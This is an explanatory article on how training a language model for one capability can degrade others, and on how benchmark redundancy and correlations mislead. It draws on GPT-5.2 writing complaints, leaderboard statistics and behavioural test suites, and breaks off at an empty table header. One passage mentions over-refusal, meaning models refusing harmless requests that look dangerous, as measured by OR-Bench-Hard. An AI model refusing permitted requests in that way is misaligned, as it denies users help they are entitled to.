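# When improving one model capability worsens generalisation in others

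## What does it mean for one capability to gain at another's expense?

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to write replies, code, translations and much else. These abilities all depend on one shared set of numbers, the model's weights, which training changes. Training a model to do better on one kind of task may therefore improve or worsen its results on others. In an older example from image recognition, classifiers that researchers made more resistant to small changes in a picture often lost some accuracy on ordinary pictures. Such losses are harder to see in language models, because they do so many things that no single test covers them all.

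A recent case shows how hard it is to say what such a loss consists of. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2, a model for its ChatGPT assistant, in December 2025, and users soon complained about its prose. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took questions from developers at a town hall in San Francisco on 26 January 2026 (ZDNet Korea, 2026). One question was about users who found the new model's writing "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. "I think we just screwed that up," Altman replied, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He explained that OpenAI had put most of its effort into "intelligence, reasoning, coding, engineering, that kind of thing", and that with limited bandwidth "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another".

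According to IT Brief UK, Altman told the same audience that intelligence should be "fungible" across reasoning, communication and programming, and that even models built for coding should "write well, too". TechRadar's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘screwed up’ the writing quality on ChatGPT 5.2* went beyond what he had said and concluded that OpenAI will always have to sacrifice some parts of ChatGPT when it tries to improve others, which is close to the opposite of his view.

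### Conflict, neglect and changed defaults

At least three different things could produce the complaint about GPT-5.2, and they call for different repairs.

One possible cause is conflict, where the training that improved coding also made the prose worse. Researchers call it negative transfer when training on one task lowers performance on another, and forgetting when a model loses an ability it had before further training. If conflict is the cause, more training on prose may undo some of the gain in coding, so the developer needs a better method.

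Another possibility is neglect. In this case the coding work did no harm, and the prose got worse because nobody worked on it. Neglect can make a new model write worse than an old one, probably because much of a model's style comes from the late stages of training, which a developer has to repeat for each new model. If the developer skips the part that concerns prose, the new model may never learn to write as well as its predecessor. The remedy is to include that part of the training.

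The remaining possibility is that the model's defaults changed. The model can still write as well as before, but only does so when the user asks. Adding a sentence to the prompt may then be enough to restore the earlier quality.

Altman's account describes neglect, and it is decent evidence of how OpenAI directed its effort, since he was in a position to know and other statements fit it. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that OpenAI was under a "code red", which its executive Fidji Simo described as a signal to "marshal resources in one particular area". That area was ChatGPT as a whole, so the remark confirms that OpenAI tended to concentrate its effort but isn't evidence about prose. OpenAI's marketing had also shifted. It introduced GPT-4.5 by talking about natural conversation and help with writing, as Search Engine Journal notes, whereas its release post for GPT-5.2 focused on spreadsheets,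 presentations, tool use and code.

None of this settles whether there was a conflict. Altman was explaining a management decision, and a company can neglect prose while its coding training also damages it. Neglect is also the more comfortable explanation for a chief executive to give, because it lets him promise that the next model will be fine. The size of the loss is uncertain too, because the complaints were impressions. The most detailed list that Futurism found came from one blogger, Mehul Gupta, who reported a flatter tone, worse translation and contradictions when the model worked through long documents. Those are different abilities, and one reviewer's experience can't show whether they declined together or for the same reason.

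Later models offer some weak evidence. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it described as its most intelligent model yet, with state-of-the-art software engineering. Reviewers at Every, a company that tests new models on its own daily work, wrote in *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable* that the model had given them writing they wanted to keep. That would be surprising if getting better at coding always made a model worse at writing. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Every called it "a real step back for writing". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, collected that verdict and others that disagreed with it, including one from a programmer who thought the model wrote much more clearly than its leading competitors. Altman conceded that OpenAI had more work to do on making the new models "nice to work with".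 So for at least one group of testers, the complaint faded and then returned. This could be explained by repeated neglect of writing, or by a conflict between capabilities that OpenAI avoided in one model but not in the next.

Changed defaults are easier to document because developers sometimes announce them. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI's prompting guide describes the model as "more concise and direct by default than earlier models". It also reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra tended towards lists and tables, and that OpenAI supplied a sample prompt for that model requesting "clear, concise paragraphs". Someone who graded only replies written without style instructions would judge the newer model's prose better or worse, depending on taste, even if both models could write the same paragraph on request.

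Another case in the guide is harder to classify. On long tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra may carry abbreviations and jargon from its intermediate reasoning into the final answer, where readers can't follow them. OpenAI again recommends a prompt to fix this, which suggests the problem is a default. But the habit could well be a side effect of training the model to reason at length, though OpenAI hasn't said so. If so, that training made the model's final answers less clear without removing its ability to write clearly. Conflict between capabilities can affect a model's default behaviour as well as its abilities, and a test has to be designed to measure one or the other.

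### Terms

Researchers need more precise meanings for several words in this subject than everyday use provides. The example of a person learning to drive can illustrate all of them.

A capability is what a model can do on a defined kind of task, such as mathematics, negation or translation. A test category is a group of test items meant to measure one capability, as the parking exercises in a driving exam are meant to measure parking. The score in a category can misrepresent the capability. For example, a learner driver who has memorised the bay the examiner usually uses will score well on the parking exercises but may still be poor at parking.

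Test data are in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training data, like a driving exam on the streets where the learner practised. They are out-of-distribution when they come from a different source, like an exam in a foreign city with different signs and driving habits. Both terms describe how the test relates to the training, so the same exam can be in-distribution for one learner and out-of-distribution for another.

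Generalisation is performance on inputs or kinds of task that training did not cover. A learner driver generalises when she drives properly down a street she has never seen. A street in her own town is an easier test than one abroad, so a claim that a model "generalises well" means little unless we know how much the test differed from the training.

Robustness means continuing to answer correctly when the input changes in ways that should not matter, or when its source shifts. A robust driver still stops at a stop sign with a sticker on it. Robustness overlaps with generalisation, since training may never have covered signs with stickers. To test robustness, though, the tester usually starts with a case the model gets right, alters it, and checks whether the answer is still correct.

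Two quantities trade off when, with the method and resources fixed, more of one brings less of the other. Both conflict and neglect fit this definition. Conflict is a trade-off within the training itself, while neglect is a trade-off in the developer's budget of people, time and computing power, which a larger budget eases.

### How a model acquires its capabilities

Developers build a language model in stages, and a loss can enter at any of them.

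In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of text. It gains most of its knowledge of facts, languages and programming at this stage. All later training is called post-training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training in which the model learns to imitate given answers, written by people or another model. In preference optimisation, the developer collects pairs of answers to the same question, marks the better answer in each pair, and trains the model to favour answers like the better ones. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The last two methods overlap, since a developer can train a scoring model on people's preferences and use its scores for RL.

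These stages don't suit every skill equally well. A computer can check millions of times, at little cost, whether code passes its tests or a sum is correct. It has no comparable check for whether a paragraph is pleasant to read, so prose depends more on human judgement, which is slow to collect. This gives a developer with limited resources a reason to focus on reasoning and code, which is one way writing can be neglected without anyone deciding it doesn't matter.

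### Comparing many models, or one model before and after

Comparing test scores across many models, as people often do, doesn't show whether training a given model on code will harm its writing. Models that score high on coding may also score high on writing, but training one of them further on code could still make its writing worse.

In an invented example, five models, A to E, differ mainly in how much pre-training they received. A tester scores each model's coding and writing from 0 to 100. She then makes three copies of each model and trains them further by equal amounts. One copy trains on code, one on prose, and one, the control, on more of the general text used in pre-training.

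| Model | Before (coding / writing) | After training on code | After training on prose | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 / 35 | 38 / 31 | 27 / 41 | 30 / 34 |
| B | 40 / 42 | 49 / 37 | 36 / 49 | 41 / 41 |
| C | 50 / 51 | 57 / 45 | 47 / 57 | 50 / 50 |
| D | 60 / 58 | 68 / 53 | 57 / 63 | 61 / 57 |
| E | 70 / 69 | 76 / 64 | 66 / 75 | 70 / 68 |

In the "before" column, models with higher coding scores also tend to have higher writing scores. The correlation between the two is 0.997, where 1 would mean the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 would mean they have no linear relation. The scores rise together because more pre-training improves both skills, which hides the conflict between them. The conflict is visible across each row, where the same model is compared before and after training. Training on code raises every model's coding score, by 7.6 points on average, and lowers every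 model's writing score, by 5 points on average. Training on prose does the reverse.

Now suppose that all five developers release only the versions they trained on code. Every one of these models writes worse than it did before that training, yet the correlation between coding and writing across the five is still 0.989. A table of released models can therefore show no sign of a trade-off even when every model in it got better at coding and worse at writing. Real score tables can mislead in a similar way, and researchers have measured a correlation that changes sign.

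The opposite mistake is to infer harm from a negative correlation. If two companies have equal budgets, and one spends everything on code while the other spends everything on prose, coding and writing will correlate negatively across their models. The correlation comes from the companies' specialisation, even though neither kind of training harmed the other skill.

Comparing a single model before and after a change in training removes the differences between models, but the comparison still needs the control. In the example, the control copies lost a point on writing on average, while their coding score barely changed. The code-trained copies lost 5 points on writing, but one of those came from further training itself, so only 4 are due to the code. Without the control, the tester would have attributed all 5 to the code, and the error could have been much larger with a less stable model.

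GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.5 make a poor before-and-after comparison by this standard. They appeared ten months apart, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much training they share. To separate the three explanations, a developer could start from one saved copy of a pre-trained model and vary only the later training. One version would get the usual post-training, including prose, plus extra coding. A control version would get the usual post-training plus an equal amount of general text. A third version would get the usual post-training without the prose portion. If the coding version wrote worse than the control, the extra coding caused the decline, and the developer could then ask explicitly for the old style to see whether the model could still produce it. If those two wrote equally well and only the third version wrote badly, Altman's explanation would be right.

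The design depends on adding the coding work to the prose work. If coding work replaces prose work instead, as it normally does when a team has a fixed budget, worse prose could result from a conflict between the two or from neglect of prose. Only OpenAI has the weights and training data to run such an experiment on GPT-5.2. Outsiders can test for changed defaults by asking the model for the style they want and judging the output.

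## How much does each further category of tests add?

To detect a loss in writing ability after training a model on code, someone has to test its writing, and the same is true of every other capability the training might harm. Nobody can test them all, so developers and the people who publish model rankings choose a limited set of benchmarks, which are published collections of test items with a fixed way of scoring them. Many benchmarks are divided into categories. Another category is worth running if it is complementary, meaning that it supplies information the others lack. A test is redundant if it ranks models almost exactly as an existing test does. Researchers have tried to use tables of published scores to measure how redundant or complementary tests are, but their methods work better for comparing models than for detecting a loss.

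### From a table of scores to a single number

The data form a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, like the coding and writing scores of models A to E in the invented example above. The simplest way to compare two columns is a rank correlation, usually Spearman's, which replaces each score with the model's rank on that test and then computes an ordinary (Pearson) correlation on the ranks. It is 1 if both tests rank the models in the same order and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders. In the example, both tests rank the five models in the same order before the extra training, so the Spearman correlation is 1, slightly above the Pearson correlation of the scores, which is 0.997.

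Six tests make 15 pairs and forty make 780, but principal component analysis can summarise them. The analyst first standardises each test by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every test has a variance of 1. She then finds the weighted sum of tests on which the models differ most, using weights whose squares add up to 1. This is the first component. The second is the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as tests. The variance of each component is called an eigenvalue. With k standardised tests, the eigenvalues add up to k, because the analysis divides up the total variance without changing it.

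Effective dimensionality (ED) turns the eigenvalues into one number:

ED = (sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of the squared eigenvalues)

ED is 1 if one component holds all the variance, and k if k components share it equally. Physicists have long used the same formula as the participation ratio, and *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) applies it to the correlations between language-model benchmarks.

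With two tests the whole calculation fits in a few lines. Call their correlation r. The two components are the sum of the scores and their difference, each divided by √2. The sum has variance 1 + r and the difference has variance 1 − r, so

ED = 2² / ((1 + r)² + (1 − r)²) = 4 / (2 + 2r²) = 2 / (1 + r²)

Two uncorrelated tests give an ED of 2. A correlation of 0.64 gives 1.42. A correlation of 0.96 gives 1.04, so the second test adds almost nothing by this measure. Because the formula squares r, a correlation of −0.64 also gives 1.42. ED therefore doesn't show whether models that do well on one test tend to do well or badly on the other.

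Adding more tests doesn't fix this. The squared eigenvalues add up to the sum of all the squared correlations in the table, so for k standardised tests ED equals k / (1 + (k − 1)q), where q is the average squared correlation between two different tests. Because the correlations are squared, ED doesn't depend on whether they are positive or negative.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the abilities estimated from them correlate at 0.89. A third, OR-Bench-Hard, measures whether a model avoids refusing harmless requests that look dangerous, and it correlates with the first two at between −0.67 and −0.77. A developer who made a model refuse more often would need OR-Bench-Hard to see whether it also refused more harmless requests, even though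 pairing that test with either of the other two gives an ED of about 1.3, which would suggest substantial redundancy.

Adding a test can also lower ED. Two uncorrelated tests have an ED of 2. Adding an exact copy of the first changes the eigenvalues to 2, 1 and 0, and ED drops to 9/5, or 1.8. ED falls because it measures how evenly the variance is spread, and the copy makes the spread less even without removing any information.

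### Six scores, fewer than two dimensions

The most extensive use of ED so far is in *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026), which computed it for 22 benchmarks in March 2026. Its main case is the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of freely downloadable models. The leaderboard scored 4,576 models on six benchmarks: IFEval (following explicit instructions), BBH (assorted reasoning puzzles), MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (reasoning about long stories) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects).

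The six scores had an ED of 1.7. This isn't quite comparable with an ED calculated from standardised tests. Sha and Zhao subtract each test's average but don't divide by its standard deviation, so tests on which models differ widely count for more. With their method, two uncorrelated tests would have an ED of only 1.22 if one had three times the standard deviation of the other. Still, the redundancy is clear from the correlations alone. BBH and MMLU-Pro had a rank correlation of 0.96 overall, and between 0.88 and 0.97 in each of the seven subgroups of models that Sha and Zhao examined.

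Sha and Zhao then removed one benchmark at a time. ED changed by less than 0.02 without MMLU-Pro and by 0.30 without IFEval. The change was largest for IFEval because it correlates most weakly with the other benchmarks. Sha and Zhao call it the only irreplaceable benchmark in the suite.

Removing MMLU-Pro did affect the ranking, though. The model in first place fell to fourth, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. When two tests measure nearly the same thing, an average over six scores counts that thing twice, and dropping one test removes the extra weight. Sha and Zhao also drew 10,000 sets of random weights for the six benchmarks and got a different winner in 38% of them. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH.

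Changes in rank are little cause for concern, because many of the models that moved were probably too close together to rank. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) examined 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard that one model is better than the one ranked just below it, and found that 391 lacked statistical support.

Redundancy has a similar effect in benchmarks of the spatial understanding that robots need. *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) compared 51 models on 12 of these benchmarks. Merging two pairs of near-duplicate benchmarks moved 22 models by three or more places in the ranking. GPT-4o, which was relatively weak at pointing to locations in a picture, rose nine places once pointing no longer counted twice.

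Navasardyan and Davtyan also measured what each benchmark adds more directly than ED does. They predicted each model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the other eleven, using a formula fitted without that model. The other benchmarks accounted for 73% of the variance in the most predictable benchmark and 32% in the least. The remaining variance includes both the benchmark's own contribution and noise. A test that gave models random scores would look perfectly unique by this measure, as they partly acknowledge. Testers should therefore check that a category gives similar results when repeated before concluding that it adds anything.

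### Why topic labels are a poor guide

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard tests whether a model can operate external software by issuing correctly formed commands, and it has 20 categories. Sha and Zhao computed the correlations between these categories across 109 models and found that they form seven groups (though the group sizes in the paper add up to only 19). Simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript fell into one group, with correlations of up to 0.84. When they analysed 1,000 individual items instead of category averages, the first component accounted for 81% of the variance and ED was 1.5.

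The live irrelevance category formed a group by itself. None of the available functions can serve its requests, so the right response is to call nothing. Scores on it correlate negatively with scores on most other categories, perhaps because a model that is quick to call functions does well on every category except this one. Counting groups is again a poor way to notice this, because Sha and Zhao's procedure groups categories whose correlation is strong, whether positive or negative.

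MMLU-Pro is even more uniform. Its 14 subjects range from physics to the humanities, yet the average correlation between two subjects is 0.95, and mathematics and physics reach 0.99. BigCodeBench, by contrast, has a single label, practical programming, but an ED of 29. To find out why, Sha and Zhao compared different sets of a hundred tasks. A set that used only the pandas software library had an ED of about 18, and one spread over seven libraries had about 19, so the variety of libraries made almost no difference. When they instead picked the hundred tasks that the same models tended to pass and fail, ED fell to about 10.

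Sha and Zhao conclude that a benchmark gains breadth from tasks that make different logical demands. Their evidence that other factors matter little is better than their evidence that logic matters. Shared libraries, difference in difficulty and length of solution together explained only 10.6% of the variation in how strongly two tasks correlate. Sha and Zhao attribute the other 89% to the logic of the tasks, but they didn't measure logic, and some of that 89% must be chance, since each correlation is based on a single pass or fail per task from each of 153 models.

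We also can't conclude that the number of categories is unrelated to breadth. Across the 12 benchmarks with an explicit list of categories, the rank correlation between the number of categories and ED was −0.04, but without BigCodeBench it was +0.96. Sha and Zhao rightly draw no conclusion from these 12 benchmarks and base their argument on the individual examples.

### An upper bound, with an exception

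Sha and Zhao warn that ED is an upper bound on breadth, not a count of abilities. On pass/fail data, chance results spread some variance over many small components, which inflates ED. In simulated data where they knew the true number of abilities, ED was 1.5 to 8 times too high, though it still put the simulated benchmarks in nearly the right order. BigCodeBench had an ED of 29, but only eight of its components were larger than those in randomly shuffled data. When they repeatedly split the models in half and compared the halves, only one component reappeared clearly and a second marginally.

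The function-calling benchmark is an exception in the other direction. Its ED was 1.5, but comparison with random data (parallel analysis) supported three components. This can happen because squaring the eigenvalues gives most of the weight to the largest. If three real abilities account for 80%, 10% and 10% of the variance, ED is only 1.52. An ability on which current models differ little hardly affects ED, but further training could still damage it badly.

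### A correlation that changes sign

The invented example in the previous section showed how a positive correlation can hide a conflict between two skills. In real data, the correlation between MATH and MuSR scores depends on which models are included. Sha and Zhao found a rank correlation of −0.64 (95% confidence interval −0.71 to −0.54) in a subset of 188 models, but about +0.5 among all 4,576. Six of the 15 pairs of benchmarks had clearly negative correlations in the subset, although all 15 were positive in the full leaderboard.

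Sha and Zhao call this a Simpson's paradox, where a relation reverses when groups that differ in some third respect are pooled, and they attribute it largely to model size. Large models tend to beat small ones at both mathematics and story reasoning, so in a collection of models of very different sizes, size could hide a negative relation, as the amount of pre-training did in the invented example. Most of the 188 models are large (161 have at least 14 billion weights), so differences in size can contribute less to a positive correlation among them.

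Their own controls don't support this explanation very well. If size were hiding a negative relation, holding size constant in the full leaderboard should reveal it. Among the 3,502 models whose size Sha and Zhao could determine, the correlation between MATH and MuSR fell to +0.32 when size was held constant, but stayed positive. In the subset it barely moved, from −0.635 to −0.625. Controlling for size therefore narrows the gap between the two correlations only from about 1.14 to 0.95. The correlation was also positive in all seven subgroups of the full leaderboard, including models with 30 billion weights or more.

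The 188 models may also differ from the rest because of selection or training style, which Sha and Zhao mention but don't pursue. The subset consists of the models with public scores for each part of the six benchmarks, and well-known models are over-represented in it. Such selection can create a negative correlation by itself. For example, if nine models cover every combination of a score of 1, 2 or 3 in mathematics and a score of 1, 2 or 3 in story reasoning, the correlation between the two subjects is zero. If only models whose scores add up to at least 4 become well known, six qualify. The correlation among those six is −0.5, because a model that is weak in one subject had to be strong in the other to qualify. Selection would have to be much stricter to overcome a correlation that starts at +0.5, so it probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

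Differences in training could explain the rest. If some of the 188 models had extra training in mathematics and others had more general training, their two scores would diverge. That might reflect a conflict, in which mathematical training damages story reasoning, or only specialisation, as with the two companies in the previous section that spent equal budgets on different things. The confidence interval also treats every model as independent, but it is unclear how many independent cases the subset contains. Collections of open models usually include many variants of the same few originals, and a single maths-heavy family could account for dozens of rows.

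Sha and Zhao nonetheless advise people choosing between models of 14 to 35 billion weights to expect a trade-off between the two scores, and developers to monitor both. Monitoring both is sensible and takes little effort. But the expected trade-off is based on 111 models from an unusual sample, and it is not a reliable forecast of what happens to MuSR when a developer trains a given model on mathematics. Sha and Zhao acknowledge this near the end of the paper, where they call for controlled training experiments.

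### How much a combined score can represent

A negative correlation has a consequence for anyone who wants a single overall score, whatever caused it. Take two standardised scores with correlation r, and any composite of them, also scaled to a variance of 1. The composite's correlations with the two scores add up to its covariance with their sum, and that can't exceed the standard deviation of the sum, √(2 + 2r). The smaller of the two correlations is therefore at most half of this, which simplifies to

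√((1 + r) / 2)

A plain average of the two scores reaches this ceiling. Sha and Zhao prove the result for positively weighted averages of two scores. The argument above doesn't depend on which tests make up the composite, so adding more tests to the average can't raise the ceiling either.

| Correlation r | ED of the two tests | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| +0.96 | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| +0.64 | 1.42 | 0.91 |
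| 0 | 2.00 | 0.71 |
| −0.64 | 1.42 | 0.42 |
| −0.96 | 1.04 | 0.14 |

Unlike ED, the highest correlation that one average can have with both of two tests depends on whether the tests are positively or negatively correlated with each other. One average can represent BBH and MMLU-Pro almost perfectly. In the subset of 188 models, no average can correlate above 0.42 with both MATH and MuSR, so a model could get much worse on one and improve on the other without the loss being visible in its overall score.

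The figure of 0.42 is a ceiling on how well a composite can correlate with models' ranks on MATH and MuSR. Sha and Zhao prove their theorem for Pearson correlations but insert Spearman values, which are Pearson correlations between ranks. Leaderboards average scores, so their ceiling depends on the Pearson correlation between MATH and MuSR scores, which the paper doesn't give. The two kinds of correlation are often close, but they can differ when many models bunch together at one end of the scale.

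### One ability or several?

If one ability produced all the scores, further categories of tests would add almost nothing to a comparison of models. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme possibilities. In the first, every benchmark measures its own ability, uncorrelated with the others. In the second, one general ability explains everything the benchmarks have in common. The widespread positive correlations rule out the first. Factor analysis, a method related to principal component analysis, can test whether the second is close to the truth by separating what the tests share from what is specific to each.

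Several studies found one dominant factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed well-known models released up to 2025, and cites an earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac with a much larger sample. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Other studies support several factors, including *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*; an analysis by Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023), which Navasardyan and Davtyan cite; and *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025).

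| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general factor, 66% of variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One component, 90% |
| Navasardyan and Davtyan | 51 | 12 | First component, 55% |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | 134 | 8 | Three factors, 77%; one alone, 47% |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, 82% |
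| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight factors |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the first component can explain most of the variance while smaller ones are also real. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, and that up to three components exceeded what random data would produce.

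The number of factors also depends on the rule used to count them. Maimon and colleagues kept components with eigenvalues above 1 and aimed to cover 85% of the variance. The eigenvalue rule is known to overestimate the number of factors in small samples, and even random numbers in a table of 60 models by 44 tasks would give many eigenvalues above 1. Their method also assumes that the skills are uncorrelated, so any general ability is divided among the eight factors. There is therefore little reason to trust the number eight, and they don't claim that it is uniquely correct. Their more useful observation is that tasks which look alike can belong to different factors. GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering tests, but GPQA was grouped under graduate-level reasoning and TriviaQA under understanding long documents. This agrees with what Sha and Zhao found about topic labels.

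However, the general factor may reflect model size or release date rather than a general ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it mostly reflects model size. Release date has a similar effect, since newer models are better at nearly everything. One component explained 90% of the variance in Krakauer's five tests, but only 77% after he removed the trend over time. For the robotics benchmarks, Navasardyan and Davtyan found that the first component correlated at 0.95 with the models' scores on general vision and language tests. Once they removed the effect of those scores, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.49 to 0.25, so roughly half of what the benchmarks appeared to share was not specific to robotics.

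Krakauer also reports negative correlations between capabilities, but his method would produce them even if no model had ever lost anything. After he removed the first component from his five tests, seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative, and the average correlation was −0.24. He concludes that beneath the general factor, improving one capability worsens others. However, all five tests had nearly equal weights in the first component, so the remainders add up to roughly zero for every model. When five quantities of similar variance always add up to zero, their correlations average about −1/4. The pattern of which pairs stayed positive (MATH with GPQA, and simple arithmetic with coding) could still be informative, but 19 models are too few to establish it, and Krakauer's own test doesn't confirm a second factor.

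The models may also be growing less alike. Sha and Zhao sorted the Open LLM Leaderboard by average score and found that ED fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 among fairly strong ones, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. They suggest that the developers of the best models had begun to train them in different ways. Krakauer reports a similar spread over time, with the first component falling from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 77% among those from mid-2024. Both results are tentative. Krakauer's groups had only seven models each, and Sha and Zhao's method of selecting models within a narrow band of average scores can distort the correlations, much as selection did with the nine imaginary models.

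On balance, the evidence for one large general factor in ordinary capability tests is strong, because the factor appears in large samples and under different methods. The number of smaller factors remains unsettled. The best evidence that a further category can add something new comes from tests of a different kind of behaviour, such as excessive refusal. Haznitrama and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 between their picture puzzles and an average of 11 standard benchmarks, but this evidence is more fragile because they tested at most ten models on the puzzles.

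### Why a redundant test can still catch a loss

All of these studies compare different models, whereas detecting a loss requires comparing a model with its earlier version. A test that is redundant for comparing different models can be essential for detecting a loss. For example, left and right leg lengths correlate almost perfectly across people, so measuring one leg per person is enough to rank a group by leg length. But a surgeon who has just set a broken leg measures both legs to check that their lengths still match.

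Sha and Zhao note that two highly correlated test items may measure the same capability, or different capabilities that happen to rise and fall together in current models. A table of scores can't distinguish these cases, but new training can, because it may change one capability and not the other.

A high correlation between two benchmarks makes it easier to see when training lowers only one of the scores. Suppose that BBH and MMLU-Pro, once standardised, have a Pearson correlation of 0.96. The difference between a model's two scores then has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.96), or about 0.28. If further training leaves BBH unchanged and lowers MMLU-Pro by one standard deviation, the difference shifts by about 3.5 of its own standard deviations. A tester who runs both benchmarks would notice this shift, but one who had dropped MMLU-Pro as redundant would see only the unchanged BBH score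 and conclude that the training did no harm.

The same thing happens with the invented models A to E, whose coding and writing scores had an ED of 1.003 before the extra training. Sha and Zhao propose considering removal when two benchmarks have a rank correlation above 0.9. That rule would have allowed the tester to drop the writing test, and she would then have missed the average loss of 5 points in writing after the models were trained on code.

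She would do better to analyse the changes in the scores. Across the example's 15 further training runs, the changes in coding and writing correlate at −0.93. ED is 1.07, which again looks like redundancy, so she also has to check the correlation's sign. Real tables of score changes need many training runs with controls, and they are much rarer than leaderboards. One relevant piece of evidence is that CapTrack, a set of tests for capabilities lost in post-training, reports low correlations between its metrics. A developer choosing which categories to keep can also measure how far training on some carries over to the others, which requires leaving whole categories out of the training.

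## What happens when a model trains on some test categories and is tested on the rest?

Early experiments that left whole test categories out of training used small language models that each did a single job, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. The researchers used behavioural test suites, which are collections of short items that each check one behaviour. A suite groups its items into categories, so researchers can leave one out of training and then see whether the model got better or worse at it.

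### How a behavioural test suite works

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method based on an idea from software engineering, where testers often check a program's outputs without looking at its code.

Suites of this kind have three levels. The top level consists of functionality classes, such as negation, which correspond to the test categories discussed so far. Each class contains several narrower behaviours, called functionalities, such as treating the negation of a positive statement as negative. Each functionality consists of test cases, such as the sentence "The movie was not good" with the expected answer "negative".

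CheckList also distinguishes three types of test. The failure rates in the table are those of Google's commercial sentiment service in late 2019.

| Test type | What the tester checks | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | The answer to a simple input matches a known label | "I didn't love the food" is negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | The answer stays the same after a change that shouldn't matter | Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline | 20.8% |
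| Directional expectation | The answer doesn't move the wrong way after a change that should matter | Adding "You are lame" shouldn't make the sentiment more positive | 34.6% |

Ordinary test scores gave little sign of such failures. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, after fine-tuning on film reviews. It classified 92.7% of unseen reviews correctly but failed 84.8% of items like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

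Many test items come from templates, so a model trained on more items of the kind it fails can learn the template without learning the capability the items are meant to test. Testing it on new items from the same template won't reveal this.

### Leaving out functionalities, classes and test types

HateCheck (Röttger et al., 2021) is a suite of 3,728 test cases for hate speech detectors, covering 29 functionalities in 11 classes. In *Checking HATECHECK*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) took BERT models already trained to recognise hateful tweets and trained them further on part of the suite, leaving out a different functionality each time. They then repeated this with whole classes and with targeted groups, such as women or immigrants.

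Accuracy rose on the functionalities and target groups that the further training left out. It fell on left-out classes, but the drop was small enough to be chance. Performance on ordinary tweets got worse, and one example suggests why. Every HateCheck item with spaces between the letters of a word is hateful. One ordinary tweet spelled out a request for a scholarship in this way, and a model's estimate of the probability that it was harmless fell from 98.5% before the further training to 1.4% afterwards.

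A year later, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, extended the design to three tasks and named the method BELUGA. Their BERT models judged the sentiment of film reviews (the SST-2 dataset), decided whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing (QQP), or answered questions by picking words out of a Wikipedia passage (SQuAD). Each task had its own CheckList suite. They compared four training configurations:

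- ordinary data only, as a baseline;
- ordinary data, then the suite alone;
- a mixture of ordinary data and the suite from the start;
- ordinary data, then the mixture.

For each configuration that used the suite, they tried plain fine-tuning and seven variants meant to improve generalisation, such as updating only the model's final layer. This made 24 combinations per task.

To compare models, they combined the average pass rate on the suite, s, with the score on ordinary data, a, in a harmonic mean:

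G = 2sa / (s + a)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. In the study's worst result, plain fine-tuning on the suite alone, after training on the ordinary data, cut the model's exact matches with the correct SQuAD answers from 84.58% to 3.82%. The same model passed about 90% of the suite, so G = 2 × 90 × 3.82 / (90 + 3.82), or 7.33. A simple average would be about 47. Even a perfect suite score would raise G only to 7.36.

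Averaged over the three tasks and eight methods, the score on ordinary data was 67.52 after training on the suite alone, 76.33 with the mixture from the start and 87.98 with ordinary data followed by the mixture, compared with a baseline of 89.20. Scores varied widely between methods. After training on the suite alone, five of the eight methods scored below 4% on SQuAD and three scored above 83%. With plain fine-tuning, training on the mixture from the start gave an average of 89.5, slightly better than the baseline. The average for this approach across all eight methods is low because other methods did badly, including three that treated the ordinary data as just one group among as many as 54.

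The next table gives the average G over the 24 combinations when the model was tested on a functionality, class or test type left out of its training.

| Task | Baseline | Functionality left out | Class left out | Test type left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
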